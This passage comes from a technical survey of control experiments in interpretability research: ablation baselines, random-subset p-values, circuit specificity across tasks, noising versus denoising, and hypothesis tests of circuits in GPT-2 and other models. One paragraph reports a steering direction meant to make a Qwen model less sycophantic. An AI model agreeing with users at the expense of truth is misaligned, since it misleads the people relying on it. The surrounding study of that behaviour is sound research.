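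Resample ablation gives the block a natural output from another image, but it disturbs the output more than mean ablation does. Suppose a block's outputs vary around their mean with total variance σ². Mean ablation moves the output by a mean squared distance of σ². Replacing the output with an independent one moves it by 2σ², so the disturbance is about √2 times as long. Resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of MambaVision-T's 12 blocks, as expected from size alone. The two methods still ranked the blocks almost identically (rank correlation 0.96). None of the three controls is both natural and equal in size, so the argument depends on their agreement.

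A control that perfectly matches the real ablation in size and location can still differ from it in direction. Later layers may be more sensitive to the directions in which a block's output usually varies, and the real ablation would then do more damage than the control for that reason alone. A positive content effect therefore shows that the direction of the removed signal matters, but it does not identify the information in that signal.

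The number of shuffles also matters. The first block of Swin-T appeared to have a content effect of 1.65 points with one shuffle, but the average over ten was 0.32. One random draw is therefore a risky control, which is a reason for caution about Nadaf's single random subspace.

### Removing several blocks together

Kousar and Zia also removed all the Mamba blocks together, or all the attention blocks together, from each of the three MambaVision models. The damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the damage from removing the same blocks one at a time, which suggests that the remaining blocks can partly compensate when only one is missing, a form of self-repair.

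Drawing that conclusion requires matching the size of the combined disturbance, not just the size of each block's disturbance. Two disturbances of length 1 add up to length 2 if they point the same way, but only to √2 if they are perpendicular. Shuffling each block's disturbance differently destroys any alignment between them and can make the combined disturbance too small. The researchers therefore added a version that uses the same shuffle for every block in a stage, which preserves the angles between the disturbances. The table gives the loss of accuracy in MambaVision-T, in percentage points.

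| Blocks removed | Real ablation | Same shuffle | Different shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six Mamba blocks | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| All six attention blocks | 20.6 | 7.8 | 4.2 |

Alignment accounts for some, but not most, of the extra damage. Across all three models, the aligned controls did only 1.4 to 2.5 times as much damage as the sum of their single-block effects. For pairs of blocks, however, alignment accounts for nearly all of the extra damage. Of the four pairs with the strongest interactions, only one did significantly more damage under real ablation than under the aligned control. Without that control, the researchers would have concluded that the blocks in all four pairs compensate for each other's content.

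### Matching the effect on unrelated text

Two disturbances of equal norm can have very different effects on the output, because later layers amplify some directions and ignore others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match the change in the model's predictions on unrelated text. If c is the length of the push and v its direction, the off-target KL is

κ = average over neutral prompts of KL(intact model ‖ model with cv added).

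For small pushes,

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the output responds to a small step in each direction. The change in a behaviour score s is approximately c v · ∇s, where ∇s is the direction in which s rises fastest. Holding κ fixed and solving for c gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv).

The comparison measures how much each direction changes the target behaviour when all directions cause the same amount of general disruption. If the interventions were matched by norm instead, the amount of disruption could differ between directions.

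The less the output responds to a direction, the further the experimenter has to push along it to reach the same κ. By the formula, if vᵀFv is 100 times smaller, the push has to be ten times as large. A KL-matched control may therefore take the activation much further from its normal range than the real intervention does. The match also holds only for the chosen prompts and length of text. Luo and colleagues used the first 16 tokens after each neutral prompt.

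Raj compared 109 steering interventions with three kinds of control: random directions of equal norm, random directions with equal off-target KL, and directions built from the same pairs of examples after randomly swapping which example in each pair was labelled as showing the behaviour. The learned directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the average effect of each kind of control was close to zero. The controls' average is easy to beat, however, because random directions increase the behaviour about as often as they decrease it. The size of the strongest controls' effects is more informative.

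Luo and colleagues report this for a direction meant to make a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. At equal off-target KL, the real direction shifted the logit difference between the two possible answers by 4.23 on average. They drew 320 directions for each of three controls. The cosine in the table measures alignment with the real direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

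| Control | Effect at the 95th percentile | Draws that beat the real direction | Draws with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random mix of the eight main directions of natural variation | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Same pairs of examples, signs reversed at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

Fully random directions are the easiest controls to beat, partly because they are almost perpendicular to the real direction. Controls with reversed signs seem more demanding because they come from the same data and procedure, and the real direction did not beat them at the preregistered significance level. But many of them have a large component along the real direction. All four that had a larger effect than the real direction had a cosine with it above 0.80, and across the controls with reversed signs, the cosine closely predicted the effect (rank correlation 0.94).

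Collecting more pairs does not solve this problem. If d_i is the difference in activations for pair i and u is the real direction with length 1, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = rms(d_i · u) / rms(‖d_i‖),

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The number of pairs cancels out. In this experiment A was 0.61, close to the measured value of 0.58. Luo and colleagues do not regard the overlap as proof that the test is invalid, but a failure to beat such controls is weak evidence that the concept is irrelevant. They recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines beside the p-value, which requires no further runs of the model.

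## Comparing with random components and with other tasks' circuits

Norm-matched controls disturb the same place in the network with different content. Circuit researchers more often keep the ablation method the same and apply it to other components. Ablating random components shows whether the chosen ones matter more than an arbitrary selection. Ablating circuits found for other tasks shows whether the damage depends on removing this task's circuit in particular.

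### The random-subset control

The procedure has four steps:

1. Ablate each component on one set of prompts, the discovery set, and choose the few components with the largest effects.
2. Ablate the chosen components on different, held-out prompts and record the damage.
3. Draw many random sets of the same size from a reference pool and measure the damage from each on the same held-out prompts.
4. Count the random sets that do at least as much damage as the chosen set.

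Step 2 uses held-out prompts because selection alone can produce a high score. Suppose none of 144 attention heads mattered and their measured effects were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. The five largest effects would still average about 2.2. The average effect of five heads drawn at random has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, so the chosen heads would score almost five standard deviations above the typical random set. On new prompts with new noise, their expected average would be zero.

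If k of the B random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen set, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

The two ones in the formula count the chosen set itself. If it were no different from a random draw, it would be as likely as any of the other B sets to rank first, with probability 1/(B + 1). If none of 1,000 draws has an effect as large as the chosen set's, p = 1/1001, or about 0.001. This is the smallest value that 1,000 draws can give, however large the real effect is.

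The simpler formula k/B would give a p-value of exactly zero here. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains that the true p-value is always positive, because a complete list of the possible draws would include the observed one. It estimates that most published p-values from tests that shuffle data at random are too low by about one divided by the number of shuffles. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the corrected formula is exact under certain conditions, including that the draws differ from each other and from the original. Random sets of five heads nearly meet that condition, since there are about 481 million ways to choose five heads from 144.

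The p-value accounts only for the choice of components. To estimate how much the result would vary with other prompts, the researcher needs a confidence interval over prompts.

### Five heads in GPT-2 small

Huang applied the control to a copying task, in which GPT-2 small reads four unrelated words, then the first three again, and has to produce the fourth. Huang used half of the 200 prompts for discovery and half for testing. Huang zeroed each of the model's 144 heads in turn and chose the five whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the correct word.

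The result is meaningful only if the code ablates the right heads. The faulty code described in the first section, which zeroed a mixture of all the heads, differed from the correct version by an average of 0.067 nats per head. A random-subset control might well have missed this error, because the random heads' scores would have come from the same code. Huang guarded against such errors with automated tests, which checked that the code zeroed only the intended head's values and that switching the ablation off restored the original output.

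The measure also has to leave room for an effect. On Huang's arithmetic task, where accuracy was already 0%, every random set would tie with the chosen one and p would be 1. On the copying task, accuracy started near 100%, and with 100 held-out prompts it could change only in steps of one percentage point. Huang therefore used log-probability, with these results:

| Heads | Average loss per head (nats) | Interval |
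|---|---|---|
| The five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Random heads from the whole model | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (5th to 95th percentile) |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (5th to 95th percentile) |

None of the 1,000 draws from either pool reached 0.412, so p = 0.001 for both. This is the smallest p-value possible with 1,000 draws, so it doesn't show how much larger the chosen heads' effect is than the random ones'. The chosen heads' effect was over three times the 95th percentile of either pool. DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, gave a similar result, with 0.586 nats for its own top five heads against 0.080 and 0.054 for the two controls.

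However, the chosen heads were almost certain to pass this control because the ranking of heads was stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves of the data. If the top five heads on the discovery prompts are also the top five on the held-out prompts, no other set of five can have a higher average. The control therefore shows that Huang did not select the heads on noise, but the top five heads for almost any task would pass it if the ranking were equally stable.

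The figure of 0.412 nats is an average of single-head effects, and Huang computed the random sets' scores by resampling the same 144 measurements. This saves many runs of the model, but the experiment never removed five heads together, so it does not show whether they compensate for one another's removal. Huang also used only zero ablation, so part of the figure may come from losing the heads' constant output.

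### Choosing the reference pool

The pool from which the random sets come determines which explanation the control can rule out.

| Reference pool | What it means if the chosen set does more damage |
|---|---|
| Whole model | It matters more than an arbitrary set of the same size |
| Complement of the circuit | It matters more than the parts that the researchers left out |
| Same layers | Its importance is not just a matter of depth |
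| Same component types | Its importance is not just a matter of how many heads and MLP blocks it contains |

If the random components are drawn from the whole model, the pool includes the chosen components. In Huang's experiment, random heads had an average effect of 0.029 nats, so the effects of all 144 heads add up to about 4.2 nats. The five chosen heads account for 2.1 nats of that total. Without them, the random average would be about 0.015 nats. Including them inflates the control, which makes the test slightly harder to pass, but the difference is negligible next to the chosen heads' average effect of 0.412 nats.

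The layer-matched pool averages 0.051, more than three times 0.015, even though it excludes the chosen heads. Four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers, where removing a head probably does more damage regardless of what that head does.

Depth had a much stronger effect in three models with about a billion active parameters each. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, chose heads by their attention patterns on four tasks, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared most of the chosen sets with ten random sets from the same layers. In OLMo 1B, the five heads chosen for continuing sequences such as the days of the week were all in the first layer, and ablating them reduced accuracy from 80.5% to zero. But ablating five other heads from that layer reduced it by 57.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. Much of the damage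 therefore came from disturbing the first layer at all. Because accuracy could not fall below zero, the comparison may understate what the chosen heads contributed.

If the random heads had been drawn from the whole model, they would rarely have included five from the first layer, and the chosen heads would have looked far more exceptional. In another case, depth made no difference. Ablating five heads spread over the middle layers of Pythia 1B lowered accuracy by 69 points on a task where the model must give a later year, while ablating random heads from the same layers had no measurable effect.

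Xu's results also show the risk of relying on one random set. For the sequence task in Pythia 1B, ablating the chosen heads lowered accuracy by 38 points, while ablating the first random set lowered it by only 3.4. Across ten random sets, the effect ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73, with an average loss of 21, so at least one random set did more damage than the chosen heads. Ten sets are still few, since the smallest p-value they can give is 1/11, or 0.09.

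Xu summarises many of these comparisons by dividing the damage from the chosen heads by the average damage from the random ones. On IOI, the ratio was 34 for the name mover heads of OLMoE (18 points against 0.5) and 7.4 for the S-inhibition heads of Pythia 1B (33 points against 4.4). Such ratios are unstable when the denominator is close to zero, as with Henry's comparison of concept directions with random ones. Measured in standard deviations from the random average, Pythia's heads stand out slightly more than OLMoE's (3.9 against 3.4).

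A test that counts only the random sets that do more damage than the chosen heads would also miss heads that interfere with the task. On a task that links people to the cities they live in, ablating five chosen heads of Pythia 1B raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 7.6 points. The chosen heads clearly affect the behaviour, but they would have a high p-value in this test.

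### How easily a circuit beats random edges

Researchers often test a circuit by keeping it and ablating the rest of the network instead. The control then keeps the same number of randomly chosen edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of 75 circuits for a copying task outperformed all 100 random edge sets drawn for it. By the formula above, this gives p = 1/101, or about 0.01, for each circuit.

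The random sets were a weak baseline because their edges came from anywhere in the graph and did not have to connect to one another. In the largest model, a typical circuit contained about 2.6% of the 80,581 edges. Copying relies on routes such as the one from the input through a first head and then a second head to the output, which has three edges. A random set as large as a typical circuit has about a 0.026³ chance, or 1 in 57,000, of containing all three edges of any particular route. A few alternative routes would not raise that chance by much, so nearly any circuit that does the task even moderately well should beat a random set.

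The 75 circuits also differed greatly from each other. The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In the largest model, pairs of circuits extracted from separate samples of the same kind of input had an average overlap of only 0.385, yet all of them passed the comparison with random edges. So beating random edges is no evidence that a circuit is the only one, or the best one, for the task.

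Comparing ACDC with another search method was a stricter test, and it distinguished between ways of choosing edges, which the comparison with random sets could not do. When a gradient-based method had to choose the same number of edges as ACDC, its circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%.

The same weakness appears in *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026), which trained a reinforcement-learning agent to prune circuits in GPT-2 small. On all seven tasks that the agent had not trained on, random subgraphs of the same size as its circuits had a faithfulness of 0.00, the score of a model with every edge cut. Khadka calls this result "specificity", but each comparison involves only one task, so it cannot show that a circuit is specific to a task in the sense used here.

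Random subsets of the 3,000 edges with the highest gradient scores would be a harder comparison and would show what the agent's own choices add. The agent searched only these edges, and Khadka observes that any sufficiently large subset of them reached the target faithfulness. In a related comparison, Khadka used the same number of top-scoring edges, and the agent's circuits were at least as faithful on nine of ten tasks.

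### Testing specificity with a second task

Ablating a set of components may do more damage than ablating any random control set simply because the model uses those components for every task. To test for specificity, Huang also measured how much ablating the five copying heads hurt arithmetic and subtracted that from how much it hurt copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so ablating the heads hurt arithmetic by about 0.273 nats, two thirds as much as it hurt copying.

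For random heads, the average difference was 0.011 nats. The reported p-value of 0.078 corresponds to 77 of the 1,000 random sets having a difference at least as large as the chosen heads' (78/1001). In the one repetition Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 prompts per task, the chosen heads' difference fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. Using more prompts makes the estimate of each head's effect more precise, but it does not remove the real variation between heads, and the chosen set has to exceed that variation.

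In DistilGPT2, the same test gave a difference of 0.492 nats and p = 0.001, so it can detect specificity when the difference is large. For GPT-2 small, the evidence supports the claim that the five heads affect copying more than most heads do, but not that they are specialised for it.

The subtraction assumes that losing one nat reflects the same amount of damage on both tasks, which may not be true. The average log-probability of the right answer was −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for arithmetic, which the model could not do at all. Any drop in its arithmetic score therefore probably reflects the loss of more general abilities, such as recognising that a number should come next. A different design avoids this problem by removing different circuits while keeping the task the same.

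### Removing the circuits of other tasks

Li and Subramani used that design in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, easy science questions, and challenging science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every component and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components kept for at least half of its prompts. They then zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

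The paper repeats everything with two methods of scoring components, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG estimates the effect of patching a component from gradients averaged over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. RelP uses a modified gradient meant to approximate real patching more closely. The paper applies both methods to whole heads and MLP blocks, and separately to individual MLP neurons.

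Their random control is the capacity-conserved control. It comes from the complement and contains the same number of components of each type as the circuit, so that both ablations should reduce the network's capacity equally. They define

necessity = [accuracy with the control ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated] / accuracy of the intact model.

For example, if the model scores 90% intact, 60% without the control and 15% without the circuit, necessity is (60 − 15)/90 = 0.5.

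To measure specificity, they write Δ(A, B) for the drop in accuracy on task A when they ablate task B's circuit. The specificity gap of task A is

G(A) = Δ(A, A) − the average of Δ(A, B) over the five other tasks B.

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 points, and removing the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 69 points on average, the gap is 1 point. The table gives averages over models and tasks, with the gap in percentage points.

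| Circuits | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks did far more damage than the random control, but hardly more than removing another task's circuit. A researcher who ran only the random control could reasonably have concluded that these circuits were important to their tasks without discovering that they were interchangeable. With RelP, the gap between a task's own circuit and another task's was somewhat larger, but the circuits did little more damage than their random controls.

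The pattern held when Li and Subramani replaced each activation with its average at that token position over corrupted prompts from the task they were measuring, so losing the components' constant output does not explain the pattern. For heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97.

Neuron-level circuits were much more specific, but less consistent from prompt to prompt. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit typically contained 88.6% of the heads and MLP blocks selected for a single prompt, but only 3.9% of the neurons. Neuron-level circuits were still only partly specific. In Gemma 2 2B, the colour task and both sets of science questions lost 55–72% of their accuracy when their own neuron-level circuits were removed, and 26–31% when another task's circuit was removed. Circuits of sparse-autoencoder features in the same model gave nearly the same results as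 neurons.

IOI was an exception, because removing its neuron-level circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged. An experiment with features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Accuracy stayed at 100% when Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the prompts. When they instead removed each prompt's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats. They infer that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the name differ between prompts. A circuit built from components that recur across prompts can therefore leave out those that determine the answer, so a small specificity gap for such a circuit is weak evidence about whether tasks share mechanisms.

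### How much the circuits removed

The gap for heads and MLP blocks is near zero largely because different tasks' circuits share many components. With EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. The overlap between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task was only 0.23, so which components a circuit contained depended more on the scoring method than on the task.

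Most of the shared components are MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit found by EAP-IG consists of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks. A model could perform few tasks after losing nearly every MLP block, regardless of which task the circuit was found for.

This also causes a problem for the capacity-conserved control. The Gemma circuit contains 24 MLP blocks, which leaves only two in the complement, so no control drawn from the complement can contain 24. In such cases, the necessity score compares sets that differ in size or type, and some of the circuit's apparent importance may come from its number of MLP blocks. The specificity gap is unaffected because it does not use this control.

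A difference in ablation size also complicates the contrast between the two kinds of component. Li and Subramani chose the top 10% at both levels, but ablating the 24 MLP blocks silenced about a hundred times as many neurons as ablating a neuron-level circuit. The blocks contain about 221,000 of Gemma 2 2B's 239,616 neurons, or 92%. The neuron-level circuits in the same model contain 2,242 neurons on average, less than 1%.

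Their results at other circuit sizes suggest that the amount removed matters. Keeping the top 30% of neurons per prompt instead of the top 10% reduced the average gap from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP. When they kept only the top 1% of heads and MLP blocks, the addition circuit became specific in most models. The experiments show convincingly that the larger circuits of heads and MLP blocks are not specific, but they don't show how much of the difference between blocks and neurons would remain if both ablations removed the same amount.

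Measuring accuracy adds to the uncertainty. If two ablations both reduce a model to guessing, the accuracy gap between them is zero even if one destroyed far more of what the task requires. Log-probabilities, which Huang used for this reason, could still distinguish them.

### Whether a shared component matters to the task

A component that many tasks share can still be essential to each of them. Li and Subramani divided the circuits of each pair of tasks into a shared core and the parts exclusive to one task, using only components selected for every prompt. Removing the core did the most damage on five of the six tasks. Removing the exclusive parts generally harmed other tasks at least as much as their own, which suggests that many of these parts are noise from the scoring method or do little by themselves. Addition was the exception, since removing its exclusive parts eliminated 95% of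 its accuracy but only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

A small specificity gap therefore counts against the claim that a component is dedicated to a task, but not against the claim that the task depends on it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes an experiment that removed a processor's transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start several video games. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. The transistors in the first group would have a specificity gap of zero, although no game could run without them.

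Some other transistors stopped only one game. The paper argues against calling any of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", because they carry out simple operations, such as adding numbers, that aren't particular to any game. A large gap can therefore be misleading too. It shows that one of the tested tasks depends on a component more than the others do, but the component's function may not be specific to that task.

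Components that language models share across tasks could be general in at least two ways. They might do basic processing that any text requires, such as turning tokens into useful representations. Or they might perform one operation on different material, as a head that copies a name in one prompt could copy a colour in another. Li and Subramani review an earlier finding that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. The researchers who found this overlap attributed it to a common algorithm. Li and Subramani are more cautious because their own circuits overlap heavily even between addition and science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common.

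The three attention heads that all six circuits share in Llama-3.2-3B include examples of both. One head sends 76% of its attention from the last position to a marker at the beginning of the text, a common pattern that carries little information about the prompt. Another sends 74% to the body of the prompt, and its targets there change with the task. In the addition task, 34% of its attention goes to the digits, and in IOI, 47% goes to the names. This head may well supply task-specific information, but attention patterns alone cannot establish that, because a head can attend to a token without passing on anything that later layers use.

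Zeroing such a head on six tasks would show that all six depend on it, and the specificity gap would be small. Counterfactual ablation is a better way to find out what the head contributes to one task. If patching in its activation from a prompt with the names swapped moves the model's answer towards the other name, the head's output carries information about the names, even though addition also depends on that head.

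## Sufficiency and necessity as separate tests

Most of the experiments in the previous section removed a circuit and measured the damage, which tests whether the model needs the circuit. A separate test is whether the circuit can do the task by itself. A circuit can pass either test while failing the other.

### Noising and denoising

Patching between a clean and a corrupted prompt can go in two directions. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts activations from the corrupted one, so it is the same operation as counterfactual ablation. If the right answer disappears, the patched part was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts activations from the clean one. If the right answer returns, the patched part was sufficient to restore it. Zhang and Nanda used denoising when they compared Gaussian noise with token replacement.

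Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and illustrate this with two logic gates. Parts A and B both feed part C, and only C connects to the output. A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted prompt. The table gives the value of C.

| Gate | Clean run | Clean run, A noised | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, A denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND (C needs both A and B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
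| OR (C needs only one of them) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The results for B are the same. Noising one part at a time therefore finds both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. In a transformer, a later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND gate, and a set of interchangeable heads behaves like an OR gate.

The type of gate also depends on which prompt the researcher calls clean. If C = 1 leads to "Mary" and C = 0 leads to "John", an AND gate for "Mary" is an OR gate for "John", because one missing input is enough to produce "John". Swapping the labels of the two prompts turns every noising experiment into a denoising experiment.

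A second example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows what denoising does not test. An imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising any one of four components (the two word embeddings, the head and the neuron) destroys the behaviour. Only the neuron restores it when denoised alone, because its clean activation already contains the results of everything before it. Denoising each component separately therefore shows that the neuron's output is enough to produce "Prize", but not which inputs the neuron depends on.

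Denoising tends to detect too few parts of the network, while noising tends to detect too many. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend exploring with prompts that differ in only one respect, because restoring a single part is then more likely to have a visible effect. To confirm a circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle and noising everything outside it.

### Four tests of a circuit

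When testing a whole circuit, the experimenter can ablate either the circuit or its complement in a clean run, or restore either one in a corrupted run. Miller and colleagues describe these four combinations.

| Prompt | Intervention | Expected result if the circuit is right | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | Performance collapses | Necessity |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | Performance returns | Sufficiency |
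| Clean | Ablate the complement | Performance survives | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted | Restore the complement | Performance stays low | Necessity |

The two tests of sufficiency fix different parts of the model. If the experimenter restores the circuit in a corrupted run, the complement can still respond to the clean signal from the restored parts and carry it to the output. If the experimenter instead ablates the complement in a clean run, its activations stay at their corrupted values, and the clean signal can reach the output only through the circuit. The circuit's parts must also compute their own outputs in this second test, whereas in the first the experimenter supplies those outputs.

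In the Nobel example, the full circuit has three edges before the output: from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron. Restoring the first and third edges in a corrupted run is enough to bring back "Prize", because the head then passes its clean output to the neuron along the second. A proposed circuit that left out the second edge would therefore pass this test, but it would fail if the experimenter ablated everything outside it in a clean run, because that would cut the second edge. As Heimersheim and Nanda put it, successful denoising identifies a cross-section of the circuit. In the extreme case, restoring the whole residual stream at one late layer always brings back the answer but explains almost nothing about how the model computes it.

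Only some published scores come from the stricter test. Of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed, four ablated the complement in clean runs, including the original work on IOI and on ACDC. The other three restored clean activations in corrupted runs. One of these three introduced the Docstring circuit, which predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The Docstring circuit's original score is therefore not comparable with the IOI circuit's.

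Recent papers also use "sufficiency" for different experiments. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, sets everything outside the proposed circuit to zero. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) injects sparse-autoencoder features into neutral inputs and checks whether a separate classifier, trained to read the model's activations, now detects the relation. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a component is sufficient for subject–verb agreement if changing its activation has about the same effect as replacing a singular subject with a plural one. That paper avoids the stricter test of ablating everything outside the component because the complement of a single component is hard to define. This is reasonable for single components, but in the last two experiments the rest of the model stays active and can contribute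 to the result.

When a study reports separate scores for necessity and sufficiency, the replacement value may account for part of the difference. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a necessity of 0.72 and a sufficiency of 0.58 for circuits of sparse-autoencoder features in Mamba, a non-transformer language model. It concludes that no single circuit is sufficient and that the circuits cooperate. But the experimenters removed circuits by zeroing them and injected them by copying activations from another input, so the two scores probably differ because of the replacement value as well as the direction of the test.

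### Three strict tests on six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests. They applied the tests to six circuits: the two Tracr circuits described earlier, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, the Docstring circuit in a four-layer transformer, and an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer. An induction circuit continues a sequence that has occurred before, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

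Let s(M) be the full model's score on a prompt, s(C) the score of the circuit with its complement ablated, and s(C̄) the score of the complement with the circuit ablated. The three strict tests have these null hypotheses:

1. **Equivalence:** the circuit outscores the model on about half of the prompts, or |P(s(C) > s(M)) − ½| < 0.1.
2. **Independence:** across prompts, s(C̄) is statistically independent of s(M), so knowing how well the model does on a prompt says nothing about how well the complement does.
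3. **Minimality:** for each edge in the circuit, the probability that removing it changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge is above 0.9.

Nobody knows which edges are irrelevant, so Shi and colleagues added a random path from input to output to the circuit, assumed it did nothing useful, and measured the effect of removing one of its edges. They repeated this 10,000 times for IOI and Greater-Than and 1,000 times for the others. They also made the significance threshold stricter in proportion to the number of edges tested.

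In all three tests, the null hypothesis describes the ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the data do not reject the null. The caption of the published results mistakenly reverses this, but the text states it correctly.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
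| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Docstring entry is unclear because the paper contradicts itself on whether the circuit is minimal. The main text says it is, but the appendix says that only the induction and Tracr circuits are, and that fewer than half of the Docstring circuit's edges stand out from the irrelevant ones.

None of the circuits found in trained models passed the equivalence test. The induction circuit outscored its model on 3% of prompts, Greater-Than on 7%, Docstring on 10% and IOI on 24%. However, the test measures only how often a circuit scores higher than its model, not by how much. A circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored 3 above the model on half of the prompts and 3 below on the rest would pass. The failures therefore show that these circuits usually score lower than their models,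 but the gap could be small.

The independence test has a similar gap. If the complement solved every prompt with exactly the same score, that constant score would be independent of the model's, and the circuit would pass even though removing it destroyed nothing. Passing is also weak evidence when the test has little power to detect dependence. The induction circuit passed with p = 0.669, but its dataset contains only 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real dependence. The failures for IOI and Docstring (p = 0.01 for both) are more informative, because they show that some information about the task survived the removal of the circuit.

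The minimality failures were large. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on how closely each circuit matched the model. The IOI circuit's match did not worsen steadily as they removed more edges, which they attribute to mechanisms such as the negative name movers.

### Comparing with random circuits

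Shi and colleagues call their other two tests flexible, because the researcher chooses the random circuits for comparison. Let F be the average difference between the model's score and the score of an ablated version, so that a lower F means a closer match. The null hypotheses are:

- **Sufficiency:** the probability that the circuit has a lower F than a random circuit is below 0.9.
- **Partial necessity:** the probability that knocking out the circuit gives a higher F than knocking out a random circuit is at most 0.9.

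Here a circuit passes if the data reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each test and used a significance level of 0.05. If the true probability of winning a comparison were exactly 0.9, the circuit would win at least 95 of the 100 comparisons 5.8% of the time and at least 96 only 2.4% of the time, so it has to win at least 96 to pass. This is stricter than requiring the circuit to be better than a typical random one.

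The random circuits consisted of complete paths from input to output rather than scattered edges. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly closer to the full model than random circuits containing 90% of its edges. The Docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

Even a random circuit this large will usually miss part of the proposed one. If it included each edge independently with probability 0.9, it would contain all of a given 50-edge circuit only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Shi and colleagues reason that if only the proposed circuit works, a random circuit should match its performance about as often as the random circuit contains all of the proposed one. The induction circuit came closer to this pattern than the Docstring circuit.

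All four circuits from trained models passed the partial necessity test when the random circuits came from the complement, but the Docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model.

### When removing everything does less harm

Shi and colleagues then knocked out larger and larger random circuits to see when this would do more damage than knocking out the proposed circuit. When they replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, this never happened on IOI or Greater-Than, and even knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit. When they used zeros instead, the pattern disappeared, and the proposed circuit's damage stood out less and less as the random circuits grew.

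They considered whether every edge of the circuit is essential, so that ablating any random circuit containing a few of those edges does about the same damage. This might explain why the comparison did not change with size. But they also found that many edges in both circuits are dispensable, and the explanation does not account for why ablating the whole model does less damage than ablating part of it.

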